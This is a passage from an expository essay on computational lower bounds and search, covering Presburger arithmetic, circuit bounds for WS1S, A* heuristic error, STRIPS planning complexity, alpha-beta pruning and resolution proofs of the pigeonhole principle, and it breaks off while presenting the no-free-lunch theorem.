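Presburger arithmetic is a language for statements about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has addition, equality, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". It has no general multiplication, but one can write 3x as x + x + x. To say that x is less than y, one writes "there is a number z such that x + z + 1 = y".

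Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* gives the example of finding the largest amount that coins of given values cannot make up. For coins worth 3 and 5, the answer is 7. A sentence of Presburger arithmetic can express this by stating that no natural numbers a and b satisfy 3a + 5b = 7, but that every larger number equals 3a + 5b for some a and b.

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, found a procedure that takes any sentence of this language and determines whether it is true. It removes the variables one at a time. For example, "there is a number z such that z + z = y" becomes "y is even", which no longer contains z. But each removal can make the sentence much longer. In 1978 Derek Oppen showed that an improved version of the procedure takes at most triply exponential time, meaning a power of a power of a power of 2.

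Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that every procedure needs at least two of these three levels. For some constant c above zero, every algorithm that decides all sentences correctly takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of length n. The proof shows how a short sentence can describe a computation with that many steps.

The main difficulty is expressing multiplication using only addition. Fischer and Rabin built a series of formulas for "x times y equals z", each of which works for any y and for larger values of x than the one before. The first formula covers only x = 0, where z must be 0, and x = 1, where z must equal y.

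Suppose one formula in the series works for every x below m. Any number x below m² can be written as x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄, where all four parts are below m. For example, if m is 16, then 200 = 13 × 15 + 5 + 0. It follows that

xy = x₁(x₂y) + x₃y + x₄y.

The right-hand side contains four multiplications, and checking that the parts add up to x requires a fifth, x₁x₂. The first factor is below m in all five, so the existing formula can handle them. The next formula in the series therefore works up to m².

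Writing out the existing formula five times would multiply the length by five at each level. Fischer and Rabin avoided this by writing it once, in the form "for every a, b and c, if a, b and c are one of these five sets of numbers, then a times b equals c". Each level then adds only a fixed number of symbols, as long as the levels reuse the same variable names.

| Level | Works for x below | Copies of the starting formula if written out | Copies with the shortcut |
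|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 256 | 125 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 3,125 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 9,765,625 | 1 |

After n levels the formula works for every x below 2^(2^n), but recording a computation takes still larger numbers. Fischer and Rabin used remainders to work with these. Two numbers smaller than the product of all primes up to some limit are equal if they leave the same remainder on division by each of those primes. This product grows exponentially with the limit, so a formula can check the multiplication of gigantic numbers by comparing remainders for primes below 2^(2^n), which the level-n formula can handle.

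Numbers this large have enough digits to record a whole run of a program, including the contents of its memory after every step. A sentence can then express that some number records a run of program P on a given input, that each step follows correctly from the one before, and that the run ends in "yes" within 2^(2^n) steps. For a fixed program and an input of n symbols, this sentence has a length only proportional to n.

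By the hierarchy theorem, some questions take about 2^(2^n) steps to answer. A program can quickly translate each of them into a Presburger sentence, so an algorithm that decided all such sentences much faster would answer the questions in fewer steps than the theorem allows. The constant c accounts for the sentence being several times longer than the original input.

Fischer and Rabin proved their bounds even for *nondeterministic* procedures, which may guess at each step and succeed if any sequence of guesses works. The Presburger bound also applies to the length of the shortest proofs in any complete system whose axioms are easy to recognise. Some true sentences therefore have no proof that a computer could write out in a reasonable time, even if it always guessed the next line correctly. This gave Rabin a stronger reason for pessimism about general theorem provers than their poor performance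 did.

But the hard sentences have an unusual form. In the multiplication formula, each level puts a "for every" inside a "there is", so the number of switches grows with the length of the sentence. Haase explains that the very high lower bounds depend on this unlimited alternation, which is rare in many applications. Sentences with only "there is" phrases, all at the front, are no harder than problems in NP, and if the number of variables is also fixed, an algorithm can decide them in polynomial time.

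Poor performance can also come from the choice of algorithm. Haase reports that a simple program based on finite automata, which read numbers digit by digit, solved small versions of the coin problem orders of magnitude faster than the variable-removal procedure in Z3, a widely used solver.

### A bound for sentences of 610 symbols

Fischer and Rabin's theorem does not by itself show how long a sentence has to be before the growth matters, because that depends on c. Suppose c is 0.01 and a computer takes a billion steps a second. The lower bound on the time needed to decide a sentence is then about four seconds for 500 symbols, almost 600 years for 600 symbols, and 10^22 years for 700. If c is 0.001, the same times apply to sentences ten times as long.

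Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, proved a bound for one specific input size. The result first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis, but no journal published it until 2002. Stockmeyer and Meyer used a language called WS1S, which describes natural numbers and finite sets of them. It can express, for example, that every finite set with at least one member has a largest member.

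Counting steps is not enough at a fixed size, because there are only finitely many sentences of up to 610 symbols, and a machine could store all the answers in an enormous table and look them up quickly. Stockmeyer and Meyer therefore counted the parts of the machine. They considered circuits made of *gates*, each of which combines two bits into one. They proved that any circuit that correctly decides every WS1S sentence of up to 610 symbols has more than 10^125 gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit into the known universe. Yet each sentence almost fits into two tweets, as the blog post *P=NP* (2017) remarks.

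The proof starts by counting functions. A function of 431 bits gives a "yes" or "no" for each of the 2^431 possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^431) such functions. The number of circuits with 2^421 gates of a standard type is smaller, so some functions have no circuit of that size. If we list all the functions in a fixed order, one of them is the first without such a circuit.

A WS1S sentence can describe this function without listing its values. For any input x, 610 symbols are enough to express "the first function that no circuit of this size computes gives 'yes' for x". A circuit that decides all sentences of this length would therefore compute the function, which no small circuit can do. The deciding circuit may use any type of gate, and one such gate can replace up to five standard ones. Turning x into the sentence about x also takes some gates. After allowing for both, Stockmeyer and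 Meyer concluded that the deciding circuit must have more than 2^418 gates, an eighth of the original figure but still over 10^125.

The argument is related to the Berry paradox, which concerns "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". That phrase has only eighteen syllables, yet it seems to name the integer. No such contradiction arises for circuits, because a function with a short description can still need many gates to compute.

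Allowing errors hardly changes the result. For sentences of up to 614 symbols, Stockmeyer and Meyer proved the same bound for circuits that use random bits and give the right answer to each sentence with probability at least two-thirds.

### Which bounds depend on a conjecture?

The theorems on chess, Presburger arithmetic and WS1S do not depend on any conjecture, and would hold even if P equalled NP. The same methods have not settled whether NP-hard problems such as the delivery round need more than polynomial time. Stockmeyer and Meyer explain that, unlike Presburger sentences, NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP) do not seem able to encode arbitrary exponential-time computations compactly.

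Diagonalisation also has a more general limitation, because it relies on running programs without examining how they work. Such an argument would still work if every program could consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. An argument that works with every oracle therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP.

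The lock with n switches shows how an oracle can separate the two classes. If the oracle only reports whether a setting opens the lock, a program can check a proposed setting in one step but needs exponentially many steps to find one that works. An oracle that solves the hardest problems in PSPACE makes the two classes equal, because it lets programs solve every problem in P or NP quickly.

By 2002, analyzing the structure of circuits had produced only small lower bounds for NP. Stockmeyer and Meyer reported that the best bounds for any NP problem on unrestricted circuits were about 3n gates for inputs of n bits. A WS1S sentence of 610 symbols takes up 3,660 bits. For an NP problem with an input of that length, the bound is only about 11,000 gates, compared with 10^125 for WS1S.

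Researchers have proved much larger bounds by restricting the method. In 1985 Alexander Razborov and Alexander Andreev showed that circuits made only of "and" and "or" gates need more than polynomially many gates for certain problems in NP. Razborov showed this for the clique problem, among others. Other researchers have proved exponential bounds for resolution proofs. But each of these bounds applies to only one kind of circuit or proof, and other methods may avoid it.

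Researchers therefore rely on conditional lower bounds for many practical problems. The table shows the status of the main claims at the start of December 2026.

| Claim | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Search without clues takes about N/2 checks, or √N on a quantum computer | None, but it covers only methods that check candidates | Proved |
| n-by-n chess has no polynomial-time algorithm | None | Proved |
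| Some Presburger sentences take more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps | None | Proved |
| Finding the shortest delivery round takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Open |
| 3SAT takes at least c^n steps for some c above 1 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| No algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero | A weaker conjecture than the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Open |

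Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved it on 16 October 2026. By the next day a computer had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. OpenAI published the result on 26 October, and Anthropic published a separate disproof a few hours later. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions to a 3SAT instance, which researchers consider harder than deciding whether one exists.

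Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to derive lower bounds for problems in databases, biology and other fields. They typically contain a reduction showing that a sufficiently fast algorithm for some problem would give a subexponential algorithm for 3SAT. The reductions are still correct, but 3SAT now has such an algorithm, so they no longer prove that the other problems are hard. Researchers can sometimes combine them with the weaker conjecture to get a smaller bound. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, Paturi was surprised by the result but said that the research built around the hypothesis would not disappear. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated.

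P versus NP remains open, but expectations have changed quickly. In June 2026, *Respect the P v NP Problem* expressed doubt that a person or a machine would settle it in its author's lifetime. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. This result shows that some easily defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. It does not imply that P ≠ NP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that after that month's results, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

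### What lower bounds leave open

Even an unconditional lower bound guarantees only that each algorithm is slow on some instances, which may differ from one algorithm to another. No single instance is hard for every algorithm, because a programmer could store its answer in advance. The hard instances in the proofs above are also peculiar. They are sentences about the behaviour of programs or about functions without small circuits, and chess positions arranged to imitate a computation.

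Stockmeyer and Meyer could show only that there must be a fair number of hard instances. An engineer can correct a circuit that is wrong on just a few sentences by adding a small table of the right answers. A circuit that is wrong on at most 10^121 sentences of 610 symbols must therefore still have at least 10^124 gates. But 10^121 is a negligible share of the about 10^1,097 strings of that length that the language's 63 symbols can form. Stockmeyer and Meyer did not know whether any constant fraction of the sentences had to be hard, and called the question "wide open".

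The input size at which exponential growth begins to matter depends on details that most proofs leave out. Stockmeyer and Meyer's general formula gives no bound for sentences shorter than 482 symbols. At 482 symbols the bound is more than eight billion gates, and it rises almost tenfold with each added symbol, passing 10^125 at 610. They expected similar calculations to be possible for most of the exponential lower bounds then known, but in 2002 they knew of no other problem for which anyone had done one. The theorem on n-by-n chess, for example, does not establish how large a board must be before perfect play becomes infeasible.

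## Can better guidance remove the exponential growth?

A blind search examines about b^d possibilities because it has no information about which of the b choices at each step leads towards the goal. Michie replied to Lighthill that stored knowledge could supply this information. A *heuristic* usually expresses such knowledge as a numerical estimate of how far a situation is from the goal. How much it helps depends partly on how accurate the estimates are and partly on the shape of the search space.

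### A* search

The standard way to use such estimates is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For each situation it has reached, A* adds the cost of getting there, g, to the estimated cost of getting from there to a goal, h. At each step it examines the situation with the lowest total, f = g + h, and it stops when that situation is a goal.

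Suppose a driver wants the shortest route from a depot to a harbour. Roads lead from the depot to an abbey (2 km), a bridge (4 km) and a farm (3 km). The road distance to the harbour is 9 km from the abbey and 5 km from the bridge. The driver estimates the remaining distance using the straight line to the harbour, which is 6 km from the abbey, 5 km from the bridge and 10 km from the farm.

| Step | Place examined | Places waiting, with their totals |
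|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot | Abbey 2 + 6 = 8, bridge 4 + 5 = 9, farm 3 + 10 = 13 |
| 2 | Abbey | Bridge 9, harbour 11 + 0 = 11, farm 13 |
| 3 | Bridge | Harbour 9 + 0 = 9, farm 13 |
| 4 | Harbour | Farm 13 |

After the second step, A* has a route of 11 km, but it keeps searching because a route over the bridge could be as short as 9 km. The bridge route turns out to be exactly 9 km long. A* never explores the roads beyond the farm because any route that way is at least 13 km long.

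This reasoning works only if the heuristic never overestimates. Such a heuristic is called *admissible*, and straight-line distance qualifies because no road is shorter than a straight line. To guarantee that a solution is the shortest, A* must first examine every situation whose total is below that solution's length, in case one of them leads to a shorter solution. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, use the number of these situations as a lower bound on the work A* must do.

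### How errors in the estimate add up

*Some Results on a Formal Theory of Heuristic Search* (Pohl, 1969) gave an early mathematical account of how errors in a heuristic affect the search. The usual model is a tree in which every situation has b successors, only one situation is a goal, and no two routes lead to the same situation.

Suppose every estimate is too low by the same fraction e, and the goal is d steps from the start. A situation j steps down a wrong path from the start is d + j steps from the goal, because the search would have to return to the start first. Its total is j + (1 − e)(d + j). This is less than d whenever j is less than ed/(2 − e), so A* has to examine about b^(ed/(2 − e)) situations.

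If the estimates are 20 per cent too low, the exponent is d/9. With ten choices at each step, a 36-step problem then takes about 10^4 examinations instead of 10^36. But a 90-step problem still takes about 10^10, and a 180-step problem about 10^20. A heuristic of this quality lets a program search nine times as deep for the same work, but the growth is still exponential.

The total work grows only in proportion to d if the heuristic's error stays the same however far away the goal is. If every estimate is too low by a constant c, A* never goes more than about c/2 steps off the right path, which limits the work at each point along it. *Exactly How Good Are Heuristics?* (Gaschnig, 1977) derives a formula for the worst case on uniform trees and also covers errors that grow very slowly.

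| Error in the estimates | Situations A* examines on the tree model |
|---|---|
| Constant | Proportional to d |
| Proportional to the logarithm of the distance | Polynomial in d |
| Proportional to the distance | Exponential in d, with a smaller exponent than blind search |
| No estimate at all | About b^d |

*Heuristic Search Theory* (Pearl, 1981) surveyed work on the average case, and by 1984 Pearl had shown that the average grows at essentially the same rates.

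The third row usually applies to the heuristics that planning programs use. Helmert and Mattmüller (2008), in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, analysed several that a program can compute from the description of a task. One of them is the cost of a solution if no action ever undid what an earlier action had achieved. The better heuristics usually gave estimates proportional to the true cost, so their error grew with the distance to the goal. Others could underestimate the cost by arbitrarily large factors.

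Heuristics help even less in another model of the problem. In 2001 Richard Korf, Michael Reid and Stefan Edelkamp analysed IDA*, a relative of A* that needs very little memory. They assumed that the estimates have the same distribution at every sufficiently deep level of the tree. If almost every situation had an estimate of 8, for instance, the heuristic would remove the last eight levels from the search. The work would fall from b^d to about b^(d − 8), but each further step would still multiply it by b. Helmert and Röger point out that the formula holds only for very deep searches and does not apply to programs that detect repeated situations.

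### Almost perfect estimates

The tree model suggests that a heuristic with a small constant error would make search easy. Helmert and Röger tested this on standard tasks from the international planning competitions. They considered a hypothetical heuristic that gives the true distance minus a constant c, or zero if the result would be negative. Nobody expects to have a heuristic this accurate in most domains. In competition domains where finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, a fast program for computing it would prove that P = NP.

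Their clearest example is Gripper, a domain in which a robot with two arms has to move balls from one room to another. It is obvious to a person that the best plan is to carry two balls at a time. Moving 16 balls this way takes eight trips and 47 actions. The table shows how many situations A* must examine to prove that no shorter plan exists.

| Balls | Actions in the shortest plan | Reachable situations | Examined if the error is 1 or 2 | Examined if the error is 3 or more |
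|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

Here, an error of 1 in the heuristic makes A* examine half of all the situations, whereas in the tree model it would never take the search off the right path. An error of 3 makes the heuristic practically worthless here.

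The reason is that the robot can move the balls in any order. Halfway through, any eight of the sixteen balls may be in the second room. There are 12,870 such sets, and each can occur in a 47-action plan. If the estimates are too low by 1, each of these situations seems to allow a plan of 46 actions, so A* has to examine them all to rule that out. The tree model does not include this because it assumes a single goal and only one route to each situation. Helmert and Röger report that all the common planning benchmarks violate the assumption about routes.

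They proved similar results for two other domains. In one, a lift collects n passengers from n different floors and takes them all to the ground floor. Each passenger is waiting, on board or delivered, and the lift can be at any of n + 1 floors, so there are 3^n(n + 1) possible situations. For ten passengers that is about 650,000, although the shortest plan has only 22 actions. If the error is 4 or more, A* can skip only 11,253 of these situations, and the fraction it can skip shrinks by a third with each extra passenger.

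The other domain is Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Helmert and Röger considered a single tower whose top block has to go to the bottom. The arm must take the tower apart and rebuild it. In between, the other blocks can sit in any combination of piles, because the arm picks them up again in reverse order. With an error of just 1, A* must examine 82 situations for six blocks, 17,045 for ten and about 103 million for fifteen.

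Helmert and Röger chose these families of tasks to prove a theorem, except in Gripper, where the number of balls determines the whole task. They therefore also counted situations for the actual competition tasks. The counts grew exponentially in Gripper and in two versions of the lift domain. The results for Blocksworld and a freight-delivery domain were less conclusive. In one Blocksworld task with nine blocks, the count rose from 411 with an error of 1 to 21,135 with an error of 5.

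Gripper is still an easy problem. The theorem limits only methods that learn about a task solely by generating successors and consulting admissible estimates. A program that treats the balls as interchangeable needs to track only how many are in each room, how many the robot is holding and where the robot is. If it also treats the two arms as interchangeable, sixteen balls give 96 situations instead of ten million. Helmert and Röger note that a planner that uses such symmetries can solve Gripper tasks of any size in low polynomial time, but that in 2008 there were few general methods for finding them. They also cite a solver for the puzzle Sokoban that solved only 5 of 90 standard levels with basic heuristic search, and 57 with additional techniques, many of them specific to Sokoban.

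A planner can also drop the requirement that its plan be the shortest. Two of the best optimal planners of the time solved no more than 8 of the 20 Gripper tasks in the benchmark, and simple breadth-first search solved the same 8 quickly. A planner called FF, which accepts any plan that works, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Helmert and Röger concluded that the main difficulty in optimal planning is proving that no shorter plan exists.

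### Planning without a shortest-plan requirement

Accepting any plan helps in Gripper, but not in every domain. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studied how hard it is to determine whether a task has any plan. STRIPS, a notation named after an early planning program, describes a situation by a list of conditions that are true or false, such as "ball 1 is in room A". Each operator has *preconditions*, which must hold before the planner can use it, and *postconditions*, which it makes true or false.

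With n conditions there can be 2^n situations, so even the shortest plan may have exponentially many steps. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64 discs. No heuristic could reduce this number, because it is the length of the shortest solution, not the amount of search needed to find it.

A program can check whether a plan exists without using much memory. To test whether it can get from one situation to another in at most a million steps, it tries every possible halfway situation and repeats the test on each half. After twenty halvings, only single steps remain. The program stores about twenty situations at a time, although it may run for an extremely long time. The problem is therefore in PSPACE.

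Bylander also showed that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. He translated computations that use a polynomial amount of memory into planning tasks, with conditions that record the contents of the memory and an operator for each step the computation could take at each memory cell. A plan then exists exactly when the computation answers "yes". The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete, even if every operator has only two preconditions and two postconditions. Unless P = PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out, no heuristic can make a planner fast on every STRIPS task, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it.

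Severe restrictions make planning easier. If operators can only make conditions true, a plan never needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem becomes NP-complete. It can be solved in polynomial time if operators have no preconditions. Bylander thought this was the only one of his polynomial cases that means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver, could easily handle. Another polynomial case includes a slightly modified version of Blocksworld, because a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up.

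Some very simple cases are still unresolved. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which every operator has one precondition and one effect. Researchers know these are NP-hard, but not whether they are in NP. Some of them may have only exponentially long plans, which would be too long to serve as the short evidence that NP requires.

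Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". They hold even when the planner knows the starting situation and the exact effect of every operator, which a planner in the real world often does not. But he set aside heuristics that solve most instances quickly and fail on the rest, so his theorem does not rule out a planner that is fast on nearly all the tasks people give it.

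### Skipping moves in games

In a game, the opponent chooses every second move, so a program can't just search for a path to a win. The basic method is to look ahead a fixed number of moves, estimate the value of each final position and work backwards, assuming that both sides play their best. If each position allows b moves, looking d moves ahead means evaluating b^d final positions.

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work. Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha-Beta* gives the example of a program choosing a move for White. The program finds that the first move leads to an even position. It then looks at a second move, and the first reply it checks wins a rook for Black. The program can skip Black's other replies, because White already has a better option and it doesn't matter exactly how bad the second move is.

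There is a limit to how much a program can skip. To show that a position has a certain value, it needs to establish that White can get at least that much and that Black can prevent White from getting more. The first part requires one good move for White at each turn, but all of Black's replies. The second requires one good move for Black at each turn and all of White's. Each part involves about b^(d/2) final positions, and the two have one line of play in common. For an even depth, the minimum is therefore 2b^(d/2) − 1. Chess Programming Wiki gives these numbers for b = 40:

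| Depth | All final positions | Minimum with alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 79 |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 3,199 |
| 6 | 4,096,000,000 | 127,999 |
| 8 | 6,553,600,000,000 | 5,119,999 |

Alpha-beta reaches the minimum only if it always tries the best move first. It can then look about twice as far ahead for the same work, but searching two moves further still multiplies the work by 40. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) report in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore presented this minimum as a lower bound for every algorithm that searches a uniform tree to a fixed depth, so better move ordering can't reduce the work below it.

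McCarthy, who had thought of an early form of alpha-beta in 1956, wrote in *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* that Knuth's analysis was almost entirely beside the point because it assumed that programs try moves in random order. He was right that good programs don't do this, but his description of the 1975 paper is incomplete. Netlib's *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* reports that Knuth and Moore fully analysed perfectly ordered trees and derived only some results for random ones. It adds that real chess programs order moves almost perfectly, which makes the perfectly ordered case the useful one.

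Baudet (1977), in *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, confirmed that alpha-beta reduces the branching factor from b to the order of b/ln b when final positions have independent random values. For b = 40, b/ln b is about 11, although the theorem leaves a constant factor open. Perfect ordering gives √40, or about 6.3. Alpha-beta therefore saves a great deal of search even with random ordering, but the search still grows exponentially with depth when the ordering is perfect.

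By the early 1990s, chess programs had come close to the smallest possible alpha-beta search. Plaat and colleagues list four whose searches were between 1.2 and 2.2 times that size. In real games, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the search tree isn't uniform. Recognising these repeated positions made the minimum about four times smaller for chess at a depth of nine moves, and about nine times smaller for draughts at a depth of fifteen. Plaat and colleagues found that the true minimum is smaller still, because a program usually stops at the first refutation of a bad move, when another might take less searching. They could not calculate this minimum exactly because doing so would take too much computation.

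### Dividing a problem into subgoals

Dividing a problem into parts can remove the exponential growth, which better estimates usually can't do. Suppose a solution has twelve steps with ten choices at each, so a blind search has to cover 10^12 sequences. If the planner knows which situations the solution passes through after steps three, six and nine, it can run four three-step searches instead. Each covers 10^3 sequences, so the total is about 4,000.

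Subgoals can remove the exponential growth only if their number increases with the size of the problem. Dividing a 120-step problem into four parts of 30 steps still leaves 4 × 10^30 sequences, but dividing it into 40 parts of three steps leaves 40,000. If the subgoals are always m steps apart, the work is (d/m) × b^m, which grows only in proportion to d.

The calculation assumes that it doesn't matter how the planner achieves each subgoal. Suppose instead that it can reach each one in r ways, each leaving the world in a different state, and that it can't tell which way was right until it tries the later steps. In the twelve-step example, it may have to examine 1,000 × (1 + r + r² + r³) sequences. With r = 1 this is 4,000. With r = 10 it is about 1.1 million, and with r = 1,000, when every three-step sequence leads to a different state, it is back to about 10^12.

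A standard example of interacting subgoals uses three blocks. Block C is on top of A, and B is on the table next to them. The planner has to put A on B and B on C. If it starts with A on B, it moves C out of the way and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, A is left at the bottom of the pile. The solution is to put C on the table first, then B on C and A on B. Adding the subgoal "C is on the table" makes the task easy, but the planner has to find that subgoal first.

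Korf called subgoals *serializable* if a planner can achieve them in some order without undoing any of them along the way. Many familiar problems have no obvious serializable subgoals. For example, someone who has solved one layer of a Rubik's cube usually has to disturb it temporarily to solve the next.

Subgoals can also interact by sharing work. If three repairs need different tools, planning each repair separately might produce trips to three shops, although one shop sells everything. Bylander proved that choosing the best set of shared steps is hard even in very simple tasks. Finding a plan of at most a given length is NP-complete even when each operator requires only one condition to be true and makes only one condition true. Finding a plan of any length for such a task takes only polynomial time.

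A* can take exponential time even when a problem splits into independent parts, because it searches over states of the whole problem. One of Helmert and Röger's Blocksworld examples consists of n separate pairs of blocks, and the bottom block of each pair has to end up on top. Reversing a pair takes four actions and doesn't affect the other pairs. But each pair can be untouched, taken apart or reversed, so the whole table can be in at least 3^n states on the way to the goal, or about 3.5 billion for twenty pairs. Each of these states occurs in some shortest plan, so A* must examine them all if its estimates of the number of actions remaining are too low by even 1. A planner that handled the twenty pairs one at a time would find an eighty-action plan with hardly any search.

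### Learning the guidance

In the examples so far, a person usually supplied the heuristic, the symmetry or the subgoals. Researchers have also tried having computers produce the guidance. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp had language models write heuristics as Python programs. For each planning domain they generated several candidates, tried them on training tasks and kept the best. The planner then always continued from the situation with the lowest estimated distance to the goal, ignoring the number of steps already taken. This can find a plan much faster than A*, but the plan may not be the shortest.

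On new tasks, including larger ones, these heuristics solved many more problems than the best general-purpose heuristics, even though they ran in a slow Python planner and the general-purpose ones ran in highly optimised C++ planners. The Python planner checked each action against the rules of the domain, so a bad heuristic could waste time but not produce an invalid plan.

This is good evidence that a computer can find useful guidance for a domain without a human expert. It is weaker evidence that guidance can remove exponential growth in general, because some standard benchmark domains have simple recipes for finding a plan. In Blocksworld, a heuristic only has to lead the planner to take apart the wrong towers and rebuild them from the bottom. Learning such a recipe can eliminate nearly all the search on tasks of any size. But Bylander's theorem implies that, unless P = PSPACE, some STRIPS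 domains have no fast recipe.

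## What does generality itself cost?

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used language models to write a separate heuristic for each planning domain. A general mechanism has to use one procedure everywhere, and Schwartz's preference for specialised algorithms reflects the suspicion that this makes it slower. How much slower depends on what that procedure can do, and some procedures are slow even on problems a child could solve.

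### Pigeons and holes

If n + 1 pigeons fly into n holes, at least two must share a hole. This is the *pigeonhole principle*. A program that reasons only by Robinson's resolution rule needs exponentially many steps to prove it.

The program starts from clauses that deny the principle. Their variables are statements of the form "pigeon i is in hole j". For each pigeon, one clause requires it to be in at least one hole. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause requires at least one of the two to be outside that hole. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, there are 420 variables and 4,221 clauses.

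An obvious strategy gives proofs of about 2^n steps, multiplied by a polynomial factor. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that this is almost the best possible, as *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* recounts. Every resolution proof has at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. The theorem also applies to most modern satisfiability solvers, which decide problems such as 3SAT. When one of them reports that an instance has no solution, its steps amount to a resolution proof, so it can't finish sooner than the shortest such proof allows. (These solvers still handle many very large industrial instances.)

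Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi simplified Haken's argument in 1996. They considered only near-solutions, in which one pigeon is left over and each of the others has a hole to itself. Every hole is then full, so "pigeon 3 is not in hole 5" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole 5". They could therefore rewrite every clause as a list of pigeon-and-hole pairs, at least one of which must hold.

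1. Every proof contains a long clause. For each clause, count the pigeons that must have a hole for the clause to be guaranteed. The count is at most one for a starting clause and n + 1 for the final contradiction. A resolution step at most adds the counts of the two clauses it combines, so some clause has a count between one third and two thirds of the pigeons. Take a pigeon A that this clause depends on and a pigeon B that it doesn't. Some near-solution leaves A out and violates the clause. Giving B's hole to A, and leaving B out instead, makes the clause true, so the clause must list A with that hole. The same holds for every such A and B, which means that the clause lists at least two ninths of all pairs.
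2. A short proof could get rid of its long clauses. Call a clause long if it lists at least a tenth of all pairs. Some pair then appears in at least a tenth of the long clauses. Put that pigeon in that hole and remove both from the problem. The clauses that listed the pair are now true and drop out, and the rest still form a proof about the remaining pigeons. If the original proof had fewer than 2^(n/20) clauses, repeating this would eliminate every long clause before a third of the pigeons were gone. But a proof about the remaining two thirds must, by step 1, contain a clause with at least a tenth of the original pairs.

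This contradiction shows that every proof has at least 2^(n/20) clauses. The bound is only 32 for 100 holes, but about 10^15 for 1,000 holes.

A program that can count avoids all this. Each of the n + 1 pigeons is in at least one hole, so there are at least n + 1 pairs of a pigeon and a hole it occupies. Each of the n holes contains at most one pigeon, so there are at most n such pairs, which is a contradiction. Proof systems that can add inequalities express this argument in a number of steps that grows polynomially with n.

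Introducing new definitions also keeps the proof short. In 1976 Stephen Cook gave a proof that repeatedly removes the last pigeon and the last hole. Whichever pigeon was in the last hole moves to the hole the last pigeon left. If n + 1 pigeons fitted into n holes, n pigeons would then fit into n − 1, and eventually two pigeons would fit into one hole. Resolution can carry out this argument if it may introduce new variables for the pigeons' positions after each move, and the proof's length then grows only as about n^4.

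Haken's theorem therefore shows a limit of resolution, not a difficulty in the problem itself. Counting also settles McCarthy's chessboard puzzle. But a more powerful rule helps only if it suits the problem. Parity reasoning, for example, can handle conditions on whether the number of true variables is odd or even. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, showed that adding parity reasoning to resolution does not give short proofs of a version of the pigeonhole principle in which the holes are numbered in binary. Language models helped substantially with the work. The smallest case the theorem covers has 4.3 billion holes, and its proofs need more than 10^55 lines.

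A more obvious contradiction isn't necessarily easier for resolution to refute either. According to *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019), Haken's counting method stops working once the number of pigeons reaches the square of the number of holes. Ran Raz and Alexander Razborov needed new arguments to prove exponential lower bounds for these cases.

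### No free lunch

Counting does better than resolution on pigeonhole problems, but perhaps every method that does better on some problems has to do worse on others. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves this in one precise sense.

They considered a finite set of candidates and a finite set of values. A problem f assigns a value to each candidate. A search method chooses a candidate, learns its value, and uses everything it has seen so far to choose another it hasn't tried. Let d be the list of values it has seen after m candidates. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any d,

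Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum covers all possible problems f. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for both methods. Even a method that always moves to lower values is, on average, as good at finding a maximum as one that always climbs.

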